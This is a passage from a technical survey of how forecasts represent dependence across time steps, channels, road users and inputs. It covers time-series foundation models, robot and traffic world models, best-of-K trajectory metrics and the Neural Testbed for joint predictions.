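Lakatos compares the methods on later dates, using the same two scores that the search optimises. The results were less clear on other measures. For temperature, no version had a significantly better regularised Dawid–Sebastiani score than the strongest Schaake shuffle, and different rank histograms favoured different methods. The search took less than six minutes for up to 129 stations. It would be much harder on a global grid, because the variogram score would involve so many pairs.

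## Forecast paths from time-series foundation models

A *time-series foundation model* is a large neural network trained on many kinds of series, such as electricity demand, web traffic and temperatures, so that it can forecast series it has never seen. Many of these models, including Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3, give *quantiles* for each future step. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below with 90% probability. These quantiles describe the marginal forecast for each step but not how the steps depend on each other.

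*Foundation Model Forecasts* surveys 53 models published up to October 2025. Only 11 generate *paths*, meaning complete sampled futures with a value for every step. The first Chronos model generated paths, but its successors switched to quantiles, which made them faster and more accurate.

### Will the stock run out?

Suppose a model forecasts a shop's daily sales for the next five days. Each day's forecast is normal with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, so the 10% and 90% quantiles are about 74 and 126. The shop has 560 units in stock and expects no delivery during that time. What is the chance that the shop runs out within the five days?

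If the days are independent, total demand has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt5=44.7$, and the chance that it exceeds 560 is 9%. If all five days are busy or quiet together, the standard deviation is 100 and the chance is 27%. If busy and quiet days always cancel out, the total is exactly 500 and the shop never runs out. The daily quantiles are the same in all three cases.

If another shop fills its shelf to the 90% quantile every morning, it has a 10% chance of selling out on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance that it sells out at least once in five days is $1-0.9^5=41\%$. If the days are so dependent that it sells out on all five or none, the chance is only 10%. Wrongly assuming independence would make the first shop's risk look about a third of its true size and the second shop's about four times its true size.

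The first shop could avoid the problem by forecasting five-day totals directly, because it would then need only a single marginal distribution. But it would have to know each question in advance and make a separate forecast for it.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* states the general result as three propositions:

- Paths determine the marginal forecasts, but marginal forecasts don't determine the paths.
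- For any continuous marginals over two or more steps, there are at least two joint distributions that give different probabilities to events over the whole path. The proof uses Sklar's theorem and compares perfect positive with perfect negative dependence.
- A finite set of quantiles doesn't even determine one marginal. It can do so if one assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, for which any two quantiles are enough.

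Marginals are enough to compute the expected total over a time window, but not the distribution of the total, which the first shop needs. The paper's advice on metrics nonetheless lists totals over a time window among the tasks that need only marginals.

### A diagnostic rule and a test of it

The same paper argues that if a set of paths has a low CRPS but a high energy score, its marginals are accurate and its correlation over time is wrong. This test is hard to apply because neither score has an absolute scale, so an evaluator needs something to compare a "high" energy score with. The energy score also reacts only weakly to wrong correlations.

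Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* that lets us check the rule. They applied the models Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, with their weights unchanged, to 14 forecasting tasks, including weather, Covid cases and economic indicators. Each task has 3 to 28 *channels* (series forecast together) and 8 to 168 future steps.

Each model's quantiles were used to make a fixed list of forecast values for every channel and step. The methods being compared could only choose which values occur together in a path, so the CRPS of every channel and step was identical for all methods. This is the shuffling test in reverse, since it adds dependence to independent values.

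Most of the methods use a Gaussian copula. For each path, these methods draw correlated normal random numbers, one for every channel and step, and replace each with the forecast value of the same rank. The correlation between steps $h$ and $h'$ is $\rho^{|h-h'|}$, where $\rho$ comes from the correlation between successive values in the history. The correlations between channels also come from the history. Another method is a version of the Schaake shuffle.

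To see which kind of dependence improved, Choi and colleagues split the variogram score of order 0.5 in two. The *temporal variogram score* counts only pairs of different steps in the same channel, and the *channel variogram score* counts only pairs of different channels at the same step. With 100 paths, the average improvements over independent values were:

| Dependence added | Energy score | Temporal variogram | Channel variogram | CRPS of the overall maximum |
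|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps | 2.65% | 21.64% | 0.00% | 24.62% |
| Between channels | 0.02% | −0.02% | 4.71% | 4.72% |
| Both | 2.52% | 21.61% | 4.69% | 26.07% |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.79% | 20.06% | 3.92% | 21.34% |

Adding the dependence between channels improved the energy score by only 0.02%, even though it improved the channel variogram score by almost 5%. An evaluator who saw only the independent version would have had no reason to call its energy score high. The energy score is therefore unreliable for judging a forecast on its own. It works better for comparing two versions with the same marginals, where even a tiny difference can be evidence. In the runs with 10 paths, linking channels improved the energy score by just as little, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero.

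Langmore's result on short-range correlations may explain part of the contrast. In a task with 7 channels and 168 hours, linking only the channels connects each value to just 6 of the remaining 1,175. Linking the steps of a persistent series connects each value to many more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adding the channel links to the temporal ones didn't clearly improve the energy score either.

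The large temporal gain mostly shows how bad the independence assumption is. Using $\rho=0.9$ for every series improved the temporal variogram score by 20.3%, not significantly less than the 21.5% from estimating $\rho$ in the same comparison. The channel correlations contained more specific information, since assigning them to the wrong channels, or replacing them all with their average, gave a worse channel variogram score on 12 of the 14 tasks. But linking both time steps and channels improved that score on only 11 tasks, and worsened it by 9% for weekly new Covid cases.

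The gains also don't prove that the added correlations are right, because a wrong correlation can compensate for the models' imperfect marginals. If both marginals of a pair are 1.5 times too wide and the true correlation is 0.5, a forecast correlation of 0.78 gets the best variogram score, because it shrinks the differences between the two values back to the right size.

### Using one series to forecast another

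All three models can read the histories of every channel when they forecast one of them, and adding dependence afterwards still helped.

In a second study, *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, the previous three plus t₀ and CITRAS-FM, use other channels' histories. They scored the forecast for one target series, so the results concern conditional marginals and not joint forecasts.

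In the simplest test, the target exactly copied another series with a delay of 8 steps, so the history contained everything needed to forecast the next 8 values. Chronos-2 benefited strongly from the other series, but the other four models still had a mean absolute error of about 0.80, the same as always forecasting the mean. A sparse linear regression fitted to the same 512 past steps, without the delay being specified, had an error of 0.001.

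TimesFM-3's error fell to 0.70 when it also received the other series' future values, even though those values contain no information about the target in that period. How the data are supplied evidently affects whether the model uses a relationship in the history.

In another test, several series were noisy measurements of the same hidden state. Going from 1 to 16 measurements can reduce the error by at most about 3.2%. TimesFM-3 reduced it by 2.6% and Chronos-2 by only 0.8%. Giving Chronos-2 the same measurement 16 times raised its error by 1%. A statistical model fitted to each history achieved a 2.8% reduction, but it had the advantage of assuming the right kind of process.

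The models also had trouble with delayed effects. Each burst in one series was followed, after a delay, by a response in the target, and the history contained nine examples. When the delay was long enough that the latest burst fell within the history, the forecasts from Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 barely reflected it. A regression designed for such events reproduced 67–78% of the response at every delay.

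Forecasters often predict an input first, such as wind speed, and then use that prediction to forecast something else, such as wind power. Choi and colleagues tested this on three real tasks by giving each model its own median forecast of the input as if it were known. For wind power, the share of outcomes inside TiRex-2's 80% intervals fell from 84% to 31%. Coverage fell and the quantile loss worsened for all five models on all three tasks, although the point forecasts for wind power improved.

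The law of total variance explains the narrow intervals. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ the target,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X]).$$

Treating a forecast of $X$ as certain drops the second term and makes the intervals for $Y$ too narrow, especially when $X$ and $Y$ are strongly linked. If they are normal with a correlation of 0.9, the intervals are less than half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 80% interval contains only 42% of outcomes. Averaging the forecasts of $Y$ over 100 sampled paths of $X$ restored TiRex-2's coverage to 80%. Averaging improved coverage in all 15 combinations of model and task, but usually not to the level of a direct forecast.

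### Generating whole paths

*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a foundation model that generates paths directly. The model uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into a realistic future. Each draw of noise yields one path covering all steps and channels in a block, so the model can learn dependence across both. A second stage of training lets it generate paths with a single evaluation of the network. The smaller version, with 126 million parameters, generates 32 paths in 52 milliseconds, while Chronos-2 with independent sampling takes 22 milliseconds.

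Yao and colleagues also assembled a benchmark of 94 tasks with six scores for paths over time. They divide each score by that of a simple forecast that repeats the last season, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and subtract it from 1. Higher results are better, and 0 means no better than the simple forecast.

One test isolated the dependence by keeping every value in PathFM's forecasts and changing only the pairing. The larger version, with 300 million parameters, scored 0.552 with its own paths, 0.532 with a Gaussian copula based on the history, and 0.467 with independent pairing. These scores correspond to an average error ratio 4% lower than with the copula and 16% lower than with independent pairing. PathFM has therefore learned something about dependence over time that the simple copula doesn't capture.

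That doesn't make it clearly better than a quantile model with added dependence. TimesFM-3 has more accurate marginals, and with the same kind of copula it almost tied with PathFM:

| Score | PathFM, 300M | TimesFM-3 with copula |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.4995 | 0.5061 |
| Energy score of step-to-step changes | 0.4595 | 0.4574 |
| Temporal variogram score | 0.6305 | 0.6171 |
| CRPS of the total | 0.5476 | 0.5586 |
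| CRPS of the maximum | 0.5234 | 0.4860 |
| CRPS of the first crossing time | 0.5924 | 0.6171 |
| All six combined | 0.5458 | 0.5446 |

The difference in the combined score isn't statistically significant. With independent pairing, TimesFM-3 scored only 0.492, so the choice of copula mattered far more than the choice between these two models. On the individual scores, TimesFM-3 did slightly better for total demand, which matters to the first shop, while PathFM did slightly better for the highest daily demand, which matters to the second. Putting TimesFM-3's values in the rank order of PathFM's paths, as in ensemble copula coupling, might combine their strengths.

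PathFM's advantage was clearest when there was little history for estimating a copula. With 64 past steps, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.403, a significant difference. With up to 8,192 steps, the gap was 0.007 and no longer significant. On a separate channel variogram score for 35 tasks, PathFM averaged 0.141 and TimesFM-3 with a copula for both steps and channels averaged 0.142. This difference was not significant either.

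PathFM's training loss combines a fair CRPS for each step with a term that keeps the model close to its original joint forecast. Adding the energy score changed the benchmark result by only 0.00002. Adding the CRPS of the mean and maximum made the result slightly worse, even though the benchmark scores the total and the maximum.

In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained versions of PathFM on chaotic systems and continued their forecasts for 4,096 steps. They measured how far the visited states were from the system's real distribution. The distance was 0.25 for PathFM and 0.59 for PANDA, a model designed for chaotic systems, compared with 0.05 for a real trajectory. But PANDA repeatedly fed its own point forecasts back in, and such forecasts tend to smooth out fluctuations. The original Chronos, which samples its paths as PathFM does, reached 0.41 after training on the same systems.

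## Simulated futures from video, robot and traffic models

A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. It generates a possible next state, uses that state to generate the one after it, and repeats this until it has produced a whole future. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the prediction for one step as a joint distribution of the next state, the next observation (such as a camera image) and a reward that rates the result, given the current state and the action. Developers use these models to train robots and test self-driving cars in simulation. Weather emulators like FGN also generate futures step by step, but without actions.

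Dependence matters between time steps, because a ball rolling left now will still be on the left a moment later, and between objects, because two cars can't be in the same place. It also matters between the model's errors at successive steps. If a model misjudges a robot's position by about 1 cm per step, checking single steps can't show whether the errors are independent, in which case they add up to about 10 cm after 100 steps, or all point the same way, in which case they add up to about 1 m.

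### One outcome per video

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes whose correct probabilities are known, such as a die, a lottery with 20 balls and a person choosing left or right at a junction. In two scenes, a ball falls through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins (a Galton board). Each model received the first image and a text prompt, and generated 32 videos per scene with different random seeds. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the outcome in each video and agreed with human annotators on 93.8% of a sample.

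The *total variation distance* compares the observed frequencies $\hat p_i$ with the correct probabilities $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_i|\hat p_i-p_i| .$$

The distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes. A model whose die always shows the same face has a distance of $1-1/6=0.83$. The next table leaves out models with three or fewer usable videos of a scene.

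| Scene | Lowest distance | Highest distance | Distance if the outcome never varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right at a junction | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Die | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Lottery | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Animated Galton board | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 (central bin) |

In each of these scenes, the worst model did as badly as one that always gives the same outcome. No model was best in every scene, and 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene that could be tested were significantly miscalibrated. With 32 videos, the test reliably detects only large errors. Chance also inflates the distance, especially when there are many possible outcomes. On the lottery, even a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.32.

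All these results concern the marginal distribution of one final outcome, given one starting image. As Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark doesn't test whole trajectories. It also never scores two outcomes together. A model could pass the die test and still show doubles every time someone throws two dice. A simple joint test would be to count doubles, which should come up in one throw in six.

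The Galton boards come closest to testing dependence, because the final bin depends on ten successive deflections. If each deflection is equally likely to go left or right, the number of deflections to the right has a variance of $2.5(1+9r)$, where $r$ is the average correlation between deflections. Most models put too many balls near the centre. This could be because balls that have mostly gone left tend to go right afterwards, or because the model keeps generating nearly the same path. The benchmark records only the final bin, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

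### A robot simulator that underestimates its errors

The Robotic World Model predicts the movements of a four-legged robot at 50 time steps per second. A later version uses an ensemble of five networks and, during training, penalises the robot for actions when the networks disagree about the results. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested whether this disagreement is as large as the model's actual errors, using the released model and ten recorded 20-second episodes.

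If the errors are normally distributed and the forecast standard deviation is correct, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation. At a single step, only 16% did, and the error was 8.3 times as large as the disagreement between networks. Each network also predicts its own standard deviation, which the method doesn't use for the penalty. The error was 1,827 times as large as this predicted standard deviation.

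The training loss explains the second figure. Training draws a random prediction from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and penalises its squared distance from the observed value $y$. The expected penalty is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is always smallest at $\sigma=0$. The energy score avoids this with its second term, which rewards spread.

Over many steps there is a further problem. The released evaluation code averages the five predictions after each step and gives all five networks that average as their next input. Suppose there are just two networks, one of which predicts that the robot moves 0.9 cm per step and the other 1.1 cm:

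| Each network continues from | Predicted positions after 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Its own prediction | 0.9 and 1.1 cm | 90 and 110 cm |
| The average prediction | 0.9 and 1.1 cm | 99.9 and 100.1 cm |

When each network runs its own rollout, a network that is ahead of another after one step is further ahead after two. Averaging their predictions at every step removes this dependence, because all the networks then start the next step from the same state. Their disagreement after 100 steps therefore reflects only the last step. The average also may not be a possible state. If some networks predict that the robot falls to the left and others that it falls to the right, the average prediction is that it stays upright.

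In Singh's test, averaging gave a coverage of 4.6% at 100 steps, and rolling out each network separately raised it to 33%. One reason it stayed below 68% is that the networks share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In models Singh trained, separate rollouts covered 42% with five networks that shared parameters in this way and 48% with three independently trained ones.

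The disagreement still showed quite well where the model was likely to be wrong. Its rank correlation with the error over the first 100 steps was 0.90. Singh tested only one robot with one gait, and didn't train a robot controller to see how much harm the miscalibration does. The released code for training controllers continues from one network's predictions at a time, so it may avoid the averaging problem, but Singh didn't test this.

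A change in how the robot chooses its actions can also make the uncertainty estimates wrong. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) calibrated a world model for a robot arm so that its prediction sets contained the next state 90% of the time. The model made larger errors on larger movements, so when large movements became much more common, coverage fell to 55%, although neither the model nor the physics had changed. Giving large movements more weight in the calibration restored coverage to 91%. These results are for single-step predictions. In a long rollout, the actions also affect which states come next, so the correction would have to account for those states too.

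### Two cars at a junction

Two cars approach a junction on crossing roads, and each is equally likely to go first. Four seconds from now, the car that goes first will be 10 m past the centre and the other will be 10 m short of it. Each car's mean position is therefore the centre of the junction. A model that predicts the mean position for each car predicts a collision, which happens in neither scenario.

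Predicting each car's most likely behaviour separately can fail too. Suppose the car that gives way stops half the time and merely slows down the other half. Each car then goes first with probability 0.5, slows down with probability 0.25 and stops with probability 0.25. Going first is the most likely behaviour for each car, but they cannot both go first.

Forecasters therefore usually generate $K$ sampled futures, but a common way of scoring them ignores which predictions belong together. Let $e_{kn}$ be the average distance between the predicted and actual path of road user $n$ in sample $k$. With $N$ road users, the usual marginal metric and its joint counterpart are

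$$\text{minADE}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_k e_{kn},\qquad \text{JADE}=\min_k\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_{kn}.$$

ADE stands for average displacement error. The marginal metric picks the best sample separately for each road user, while the joint metric has to use the same sample for everyone. (Versions that use only the final position are called FDE and JFDE.)

Suppose a forecast for the junction has two samples, one in which both cars cross and one in which both wait. Car A actually crosses and Car B waits. The marginal metric takes Car A from the first sample and Car B from the second, and gives a final error of zero. But in each sample one of the cars is 20 m from its true position, so the joint error, averaged over the two cars, is 10 m. A forecast with the two correct scenarios would have an error of zero on both metrics.

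*Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) applied both metrics to forecasts of pedestrians' paths over 4.8 seconds, with 20 samples per forecast. The joint error was often about twice the marginal error. The gap was largest in crowds, because combining the best paths from different samples lowers the marginal error more when there are more people. In a scene with 1.4 pedestrians on average, the AgentFormer model had a marginal error of 0.45 m and a joint error of 0.48 m. In a scene with 25.7, the errors were 0.25 m and 0.62 m.

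They then added the joint error to AgentFormer's training loss. Over five scenes, this improved the joint error by 7% and worsened the marginal error by 5%. The share of predicted pedestrians who collided fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, compared with 0.5% among real pedestrians. A second measure of collisions got slightly worse.

### Why best-of-K metrics aren't proper

The joint metric still counts only the best of the $K$ samples, so it rewards covering every possibility instead of giving the right probabilities. Suppose Car A goes first with probability 0.9, and a forecaster draws six futures independently, in each of which Car A goes first with probability $p$. The error is zero if any sample is correct, and 20 m per car otherwise. The chance that all six are wrong is

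$$0.9(1-p)^6+0.1\,p^6 .$$

An honest forecaster with $p=0.9$ has a 5.3% chance of missing the outcome and an expected error of 1.06 m. The best choice is $p=0.61$, which lowers the chance of a miss to 0.8% and the expected error to 0.17 m. With more samples, the best $p$ moves closer to 0.5. A forecaster who is allowed to choose the samples deliberately can include both scenarios and always get a perfect score, whatever the true probability.

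Using such a metric as a training loss has a similar effect on continuous quantities. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that a model trained this way learns approximately the square root of the true density. For a single quantity, the nearest of $K$ samples from a density $p$ lies at an average distance of about $1/(2Kp(y))$ from the outcome $y$, so if outcomes have density $q$, the expected error is smallest when $p$ is proportional to $\sqrt q$. For a normal distribution, this makes the forecast standard deviation 1.41 times the true value.

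Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, also found best-of-$K$ metrics inadequate as scoring rules. The energy score works for these forecasts because it needs only samples and uses all of them. *Branch-JEPA* (2026), a study of a world model, computes it on complete 60-step trajectories. For fitting models of how drivers follow the car ahead, *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) recommends the energy score, with the variogram score as a complement that is more sensitive to dependence.

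### The Sim Agents realism score

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public benchmark for simulated traffic that uses the whole set of samples. Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, provides a map and about one second of recorded traffic. Entrants submit 32 simulations of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

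The simulated road users must respond to each other every tenth of a second. This can create dependence even if a separate copy of the model controls each car. For example, if two cars start to cross a junction at the same time, each can brake in response to the other's movement. But frequent updates also give errors more chances to build up. One model scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second.

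To compute the score, the benchmark makes a histogram of each feature, such as a car's speed, from the 32 simulations. It then calculates how likely the recorded values are under that histogram. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten features in the current version, including a traffic-light violation measure added in 2025. The realism score is a weighted average of the features' likelihoods, and higher is better.

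Three of the features depend on several road users at once: collisions, the distance to the nearest object, and the time until a collision if speeds stay constant. The score can therefore detect the impossible forecast for the junction. But it treats each feature separately, so it can miss errors in how the features depend on one another.

It also misses much of the dependence over time, because it pools the values from all eight seconds. A car that waits for four seconds and then drives can have the same speed histogram as one that drives first and then waits. Cornelisse tested how this affects the scoring of collisions in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On scenarios without collisions, 32 copies of the recorded trajectories scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each copy reduced the score to 0.57, while adding a collision at every time step of a single copy barely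 changed it.

The score isn't proper either. For collisions, it uses the stated probability of what happened instead of the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a car has a 2% chance of a collision. A simulator with the correct rate gets an expected value of $0.98^2+0.02^2=0.961$ for this feature, while one whose cars never collide gets 0.98. The rain example in the first section had the same flaw, because penalising the absolute difference rewarded false certainty. According to Cornelisse, collisions make up a quarter of the total score, so the incentive to understate their risk is substantial.

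In 2023, the best entry scored 0.645, and a simulation in which cars kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287. Copying the actual recorded future scored only 0.722, because pooling the time steps spreads the probability over many values. Scores under the 2025 rules are higher and not directly comparable. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.3985 for constant velocity and 0.7855 for the SMART-R1 model. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for RLFTSim. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there are no formal competitions in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

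Differences of 0.001 between the top models' realism scores are weak evidence of which one gets the dependence between road users right. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the best realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than models trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves, whose realism score reached 0.725. Errors in the recordings also distort the ranking. Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of recorded trajectories, almost all of them probably labelling errors. A simulator that reproduced the recorded drives exactly, except that it had no collisions or departures from the road, scored only 0.72.

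## Joint predictions of neural networks across many inputs

The labels that a classifier predicts for different pictures can depend on each other given what the classifier has learned, even though the things pictured usually don't affect each other physically. Suppose a classifier for medical scans has seen almost no scans from a new type of machine. It is given 20 of them, all showing a grey patch that could be a tumour or a harmless artefact of the machine, so it gives each scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour. If the patch has the same cause in all 20 scans, the true label of one would settle the other 19, but 20 separate forecasts of 50% don't express this.

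Machine-learning researchers distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what a model hasn't learned and can be reduced with more data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data the model gets. If the labels of different inputs would be independent for someone who knew the true probabilities, only epistemic uncertainty can make them dependent in the model's predictions.

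### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability.

| | Fair coin | Two heads or two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one flip | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on both of two flips | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads again after a first head | 1/2 | 1 |

More generally, if a coin has an unknown probability $p$ of heads,

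$$P(\text{two heads})=E[p^2]=(E[p])^2+\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The first term is the value under independence, which is 1/4 for both coins. The second measures the epistemic uncertainty, which is 0 for the fair coin and 1/4 for the other.

Someone who wants as many heads as possible should flip the second coin first, then keep flipping it if it shows heads and switch to the fair coin if it shows tails. In the long run, this gives heads on an average of 75% of flips, compared with 50% for the fair coin alone. The marginal forecasts are both 1/2, so they give no reason to start with one coin rather than the other.

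A neural network can express such dependence if it comes in several versions, such as the members of an ensemble. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ and $M$ versions, the joint forecast is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat p_m(y_t\mid x_t).$$

The joint forecast multiplies the probabilities within each version, then averages the products over the versions. If one network gives each of two scans a 0.9 chance of showing a tumour and another gives each a 0.1 chance, the chance that both show tumours is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. Averaging before multiplying would give $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A single ordinary classifier has only one version ($M=1$), so its joint forecast always treats the labels as independent.

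An *epistemic neural network* produces many versions of one network by adding a random vector to its input. Every input in a joint forecast gets the same vector, much as every point on the globe does in FGN. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses these networks to choose molecules in batches. Dependence matters there because near-identical molecules in a batch may all fail for the same reason.

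### The expected KL divergence

To score joint forecasts of labels, researchers have used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average amount by which a forecast's log score is worse than that of a reference distribution $P$:

$$d^{\,\tau}_{\mathrm{KL}}=E\left[\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_\tau}P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)\log\frac{P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)}{\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)}\right].$$

The expectation is over possible problems, training data and test inputs. The divergence tests marginal forecasts when $\tau=1$ and joint forecasts when $\tau$ is larger. Osband and colleagues use the true label probabilities as $P$, while *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses the best forecast that the training data allow. The two versions differ by the same amount for every model, so they rank models identically.

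For the coin with two heads or two tails, a forecaster who expects independent fair flips has a divergence of $\tau\log 2$ from the true probabilities over $\tau$ flips. A forecaster who knows that the two sides match, but not whether they are heads or tails, has a divergence of $\log 2$ for any number of flips. Both divergences are 0.69 for one flip, but for ten flips they are 6.93 and 0.69. The true probabilities $P$ are unknown for real data, but the average joint log score gives the same ranking.

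### Why decisions need more than marginals

Wen and colleagues first show that a small joint divergence is enough for good decisions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the action and the $\tau$ outcomes. Choosing the action with the highest expected reward under the forecast then loses at most $\sqrt{2d^{\,\tau}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ on average, compared with using the best possible forecast. A divergence of 0.02 limits the average loss to 0.2. At a divergence of 0.5 or more, the bound is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

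Good marginals do not guarantee this. In one of their examples, a film service recommends two films and wants the viewer to like at least one. Viewers come in two equally common types, and the service doesn't know which type this viewer is.

| Chance of liking | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of viewer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type of viewer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
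| Unknown type | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal probabilities of being liked, but there is a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither. The viewer will almost certainly like at least one of films 1 and 2.

A second example is a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions and sees only the result of the chosen one. All but one of the actions give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The remaining action gives that reward either always or never, with equal probability, so its marginal forecast is also 0.5. The best plan is to try this action first, but the agent can't distinguish it from the others without a joint forecast over repeated tries. If the agent tries 100 actions in random order, it takes about 50 attempts on average to reach the right one.

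Joint forecasts can matter even when only marginal forecasts are scored, if the forecasts are made one after another. After the first flip of the two-headed or two-tailed coin, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 0 or 1, and a joint forecast already contains that conditional probability. Wen and colleagues prove a general version for models that update their parameters after each example without storing the old data. For such a model's marginal forecasts to stay within a total divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the best possible ones, its parameters must retain all but $\varepsilon$ of the information that past data contain about the joint distribution of the remaining outcomes.

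They also prove a guarantee for bandit problems with yes-or-no rewards. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. If the joint forecasts of $\tau$ rounds of outcomes always have a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, the expected regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\log K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)T .$$

This holds for a variant of *Thompson sampling*, a method that draws one possible world from the forecast and takes the action that would be best in it. The variant can require a lot of computation, and the bound is weak when $\tau$ is small. With 10 actions and $\tau=10$, the term $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ is 2.2 per step, but the loss per step can never exceed 1. The bound becomes informative only when $\tau$ exceeds 50. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether joint forecasts for about ten inputs lead to better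 decisions.

### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to evaluate joint predictions. Each problem starts with a small random neural network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. Its outputs determine the probabilities of two labels for any point in the plane, and a temperature setting controls how random the labels are. The Testbed draws points from a normal distribution, draws a label for each, and gives a learning method between 1 and 1,000 of these examples. Because the generating network is known, the Testbed can use any number of test points to estimate how far the method's predictions diverge from the true probabilities.

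The seven methods compared were standard at the time, and their networks were tiny even then:

| Method | Source of different versions | Divergence, 1 input | Divergence, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | Different random starting weights | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | Units switched off at random | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | A learned distribution for each weight | 0.129 | 1.375 |
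| Hypermodel | A random vector turned into weights | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | A fixed random network added to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | Noise added to the training steps | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Accuracy was between 79.0% and 79.6% for all seven methods. On ten inputs, the ensemble with prior functions had a divergence 0.35 lower than the single network, so the joint probability it gave the observed labels was about 1.4 times as high on (geometric) average. The plain ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop were among the most popular ways to estimate a network's uncertainty, but they did about as well as the single network, which assumes independence. Langevin sampling did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

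Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* why the members of a plain ensemble can disagree too little. Linear regression with a strictly convex loss has only one best solution, so all members end up identical and the ensemble expresses no epistemic uncertainty. Neural networks have many solutions, so their members do differ, but often not enough. To increase the disagreement, each member adds its own *prior function*, a random network whose weights never change, to a trainable network. Training cancels out the prior function near the data, but the members still disagree elsewhere. On the image data set CIFAR-10, prior functions clearly improved the joint forecasts of a 100-member ensemble, while the marginal forecasts stayed about the same.

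*Bootstrapping*, which trains each ensemble member on a different random part of the data, helped mainly when some labels were noisier than others. When Dwaracherla and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, prior functions alone gave almost no benefit, but adding mild bootstrapping improved the joint forecasts.

For the decision test, Osband and colleagues used bandit problems with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. They ran Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps with forecasts from every method except Langevin sampling, which was too slow. Methods with a lower joint divergence on the Testbed had clearly lower regret. The marginal divergence did not correlate significantly with regret, but the marginal scores varied so little between methods that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

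The researchers, some of whom had helped invent hypermodels and prior functions, tuned all methods on a combination of the Testbed's marginal and joint scores. The joint results still held up when they changed the generating network's width from 5 to 100 units or replaced its activation function. Marginal scores were much less stable, and the methods' ranking by marginal score tended to reverse under some of these changes.

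### Why random test inputs reveal little

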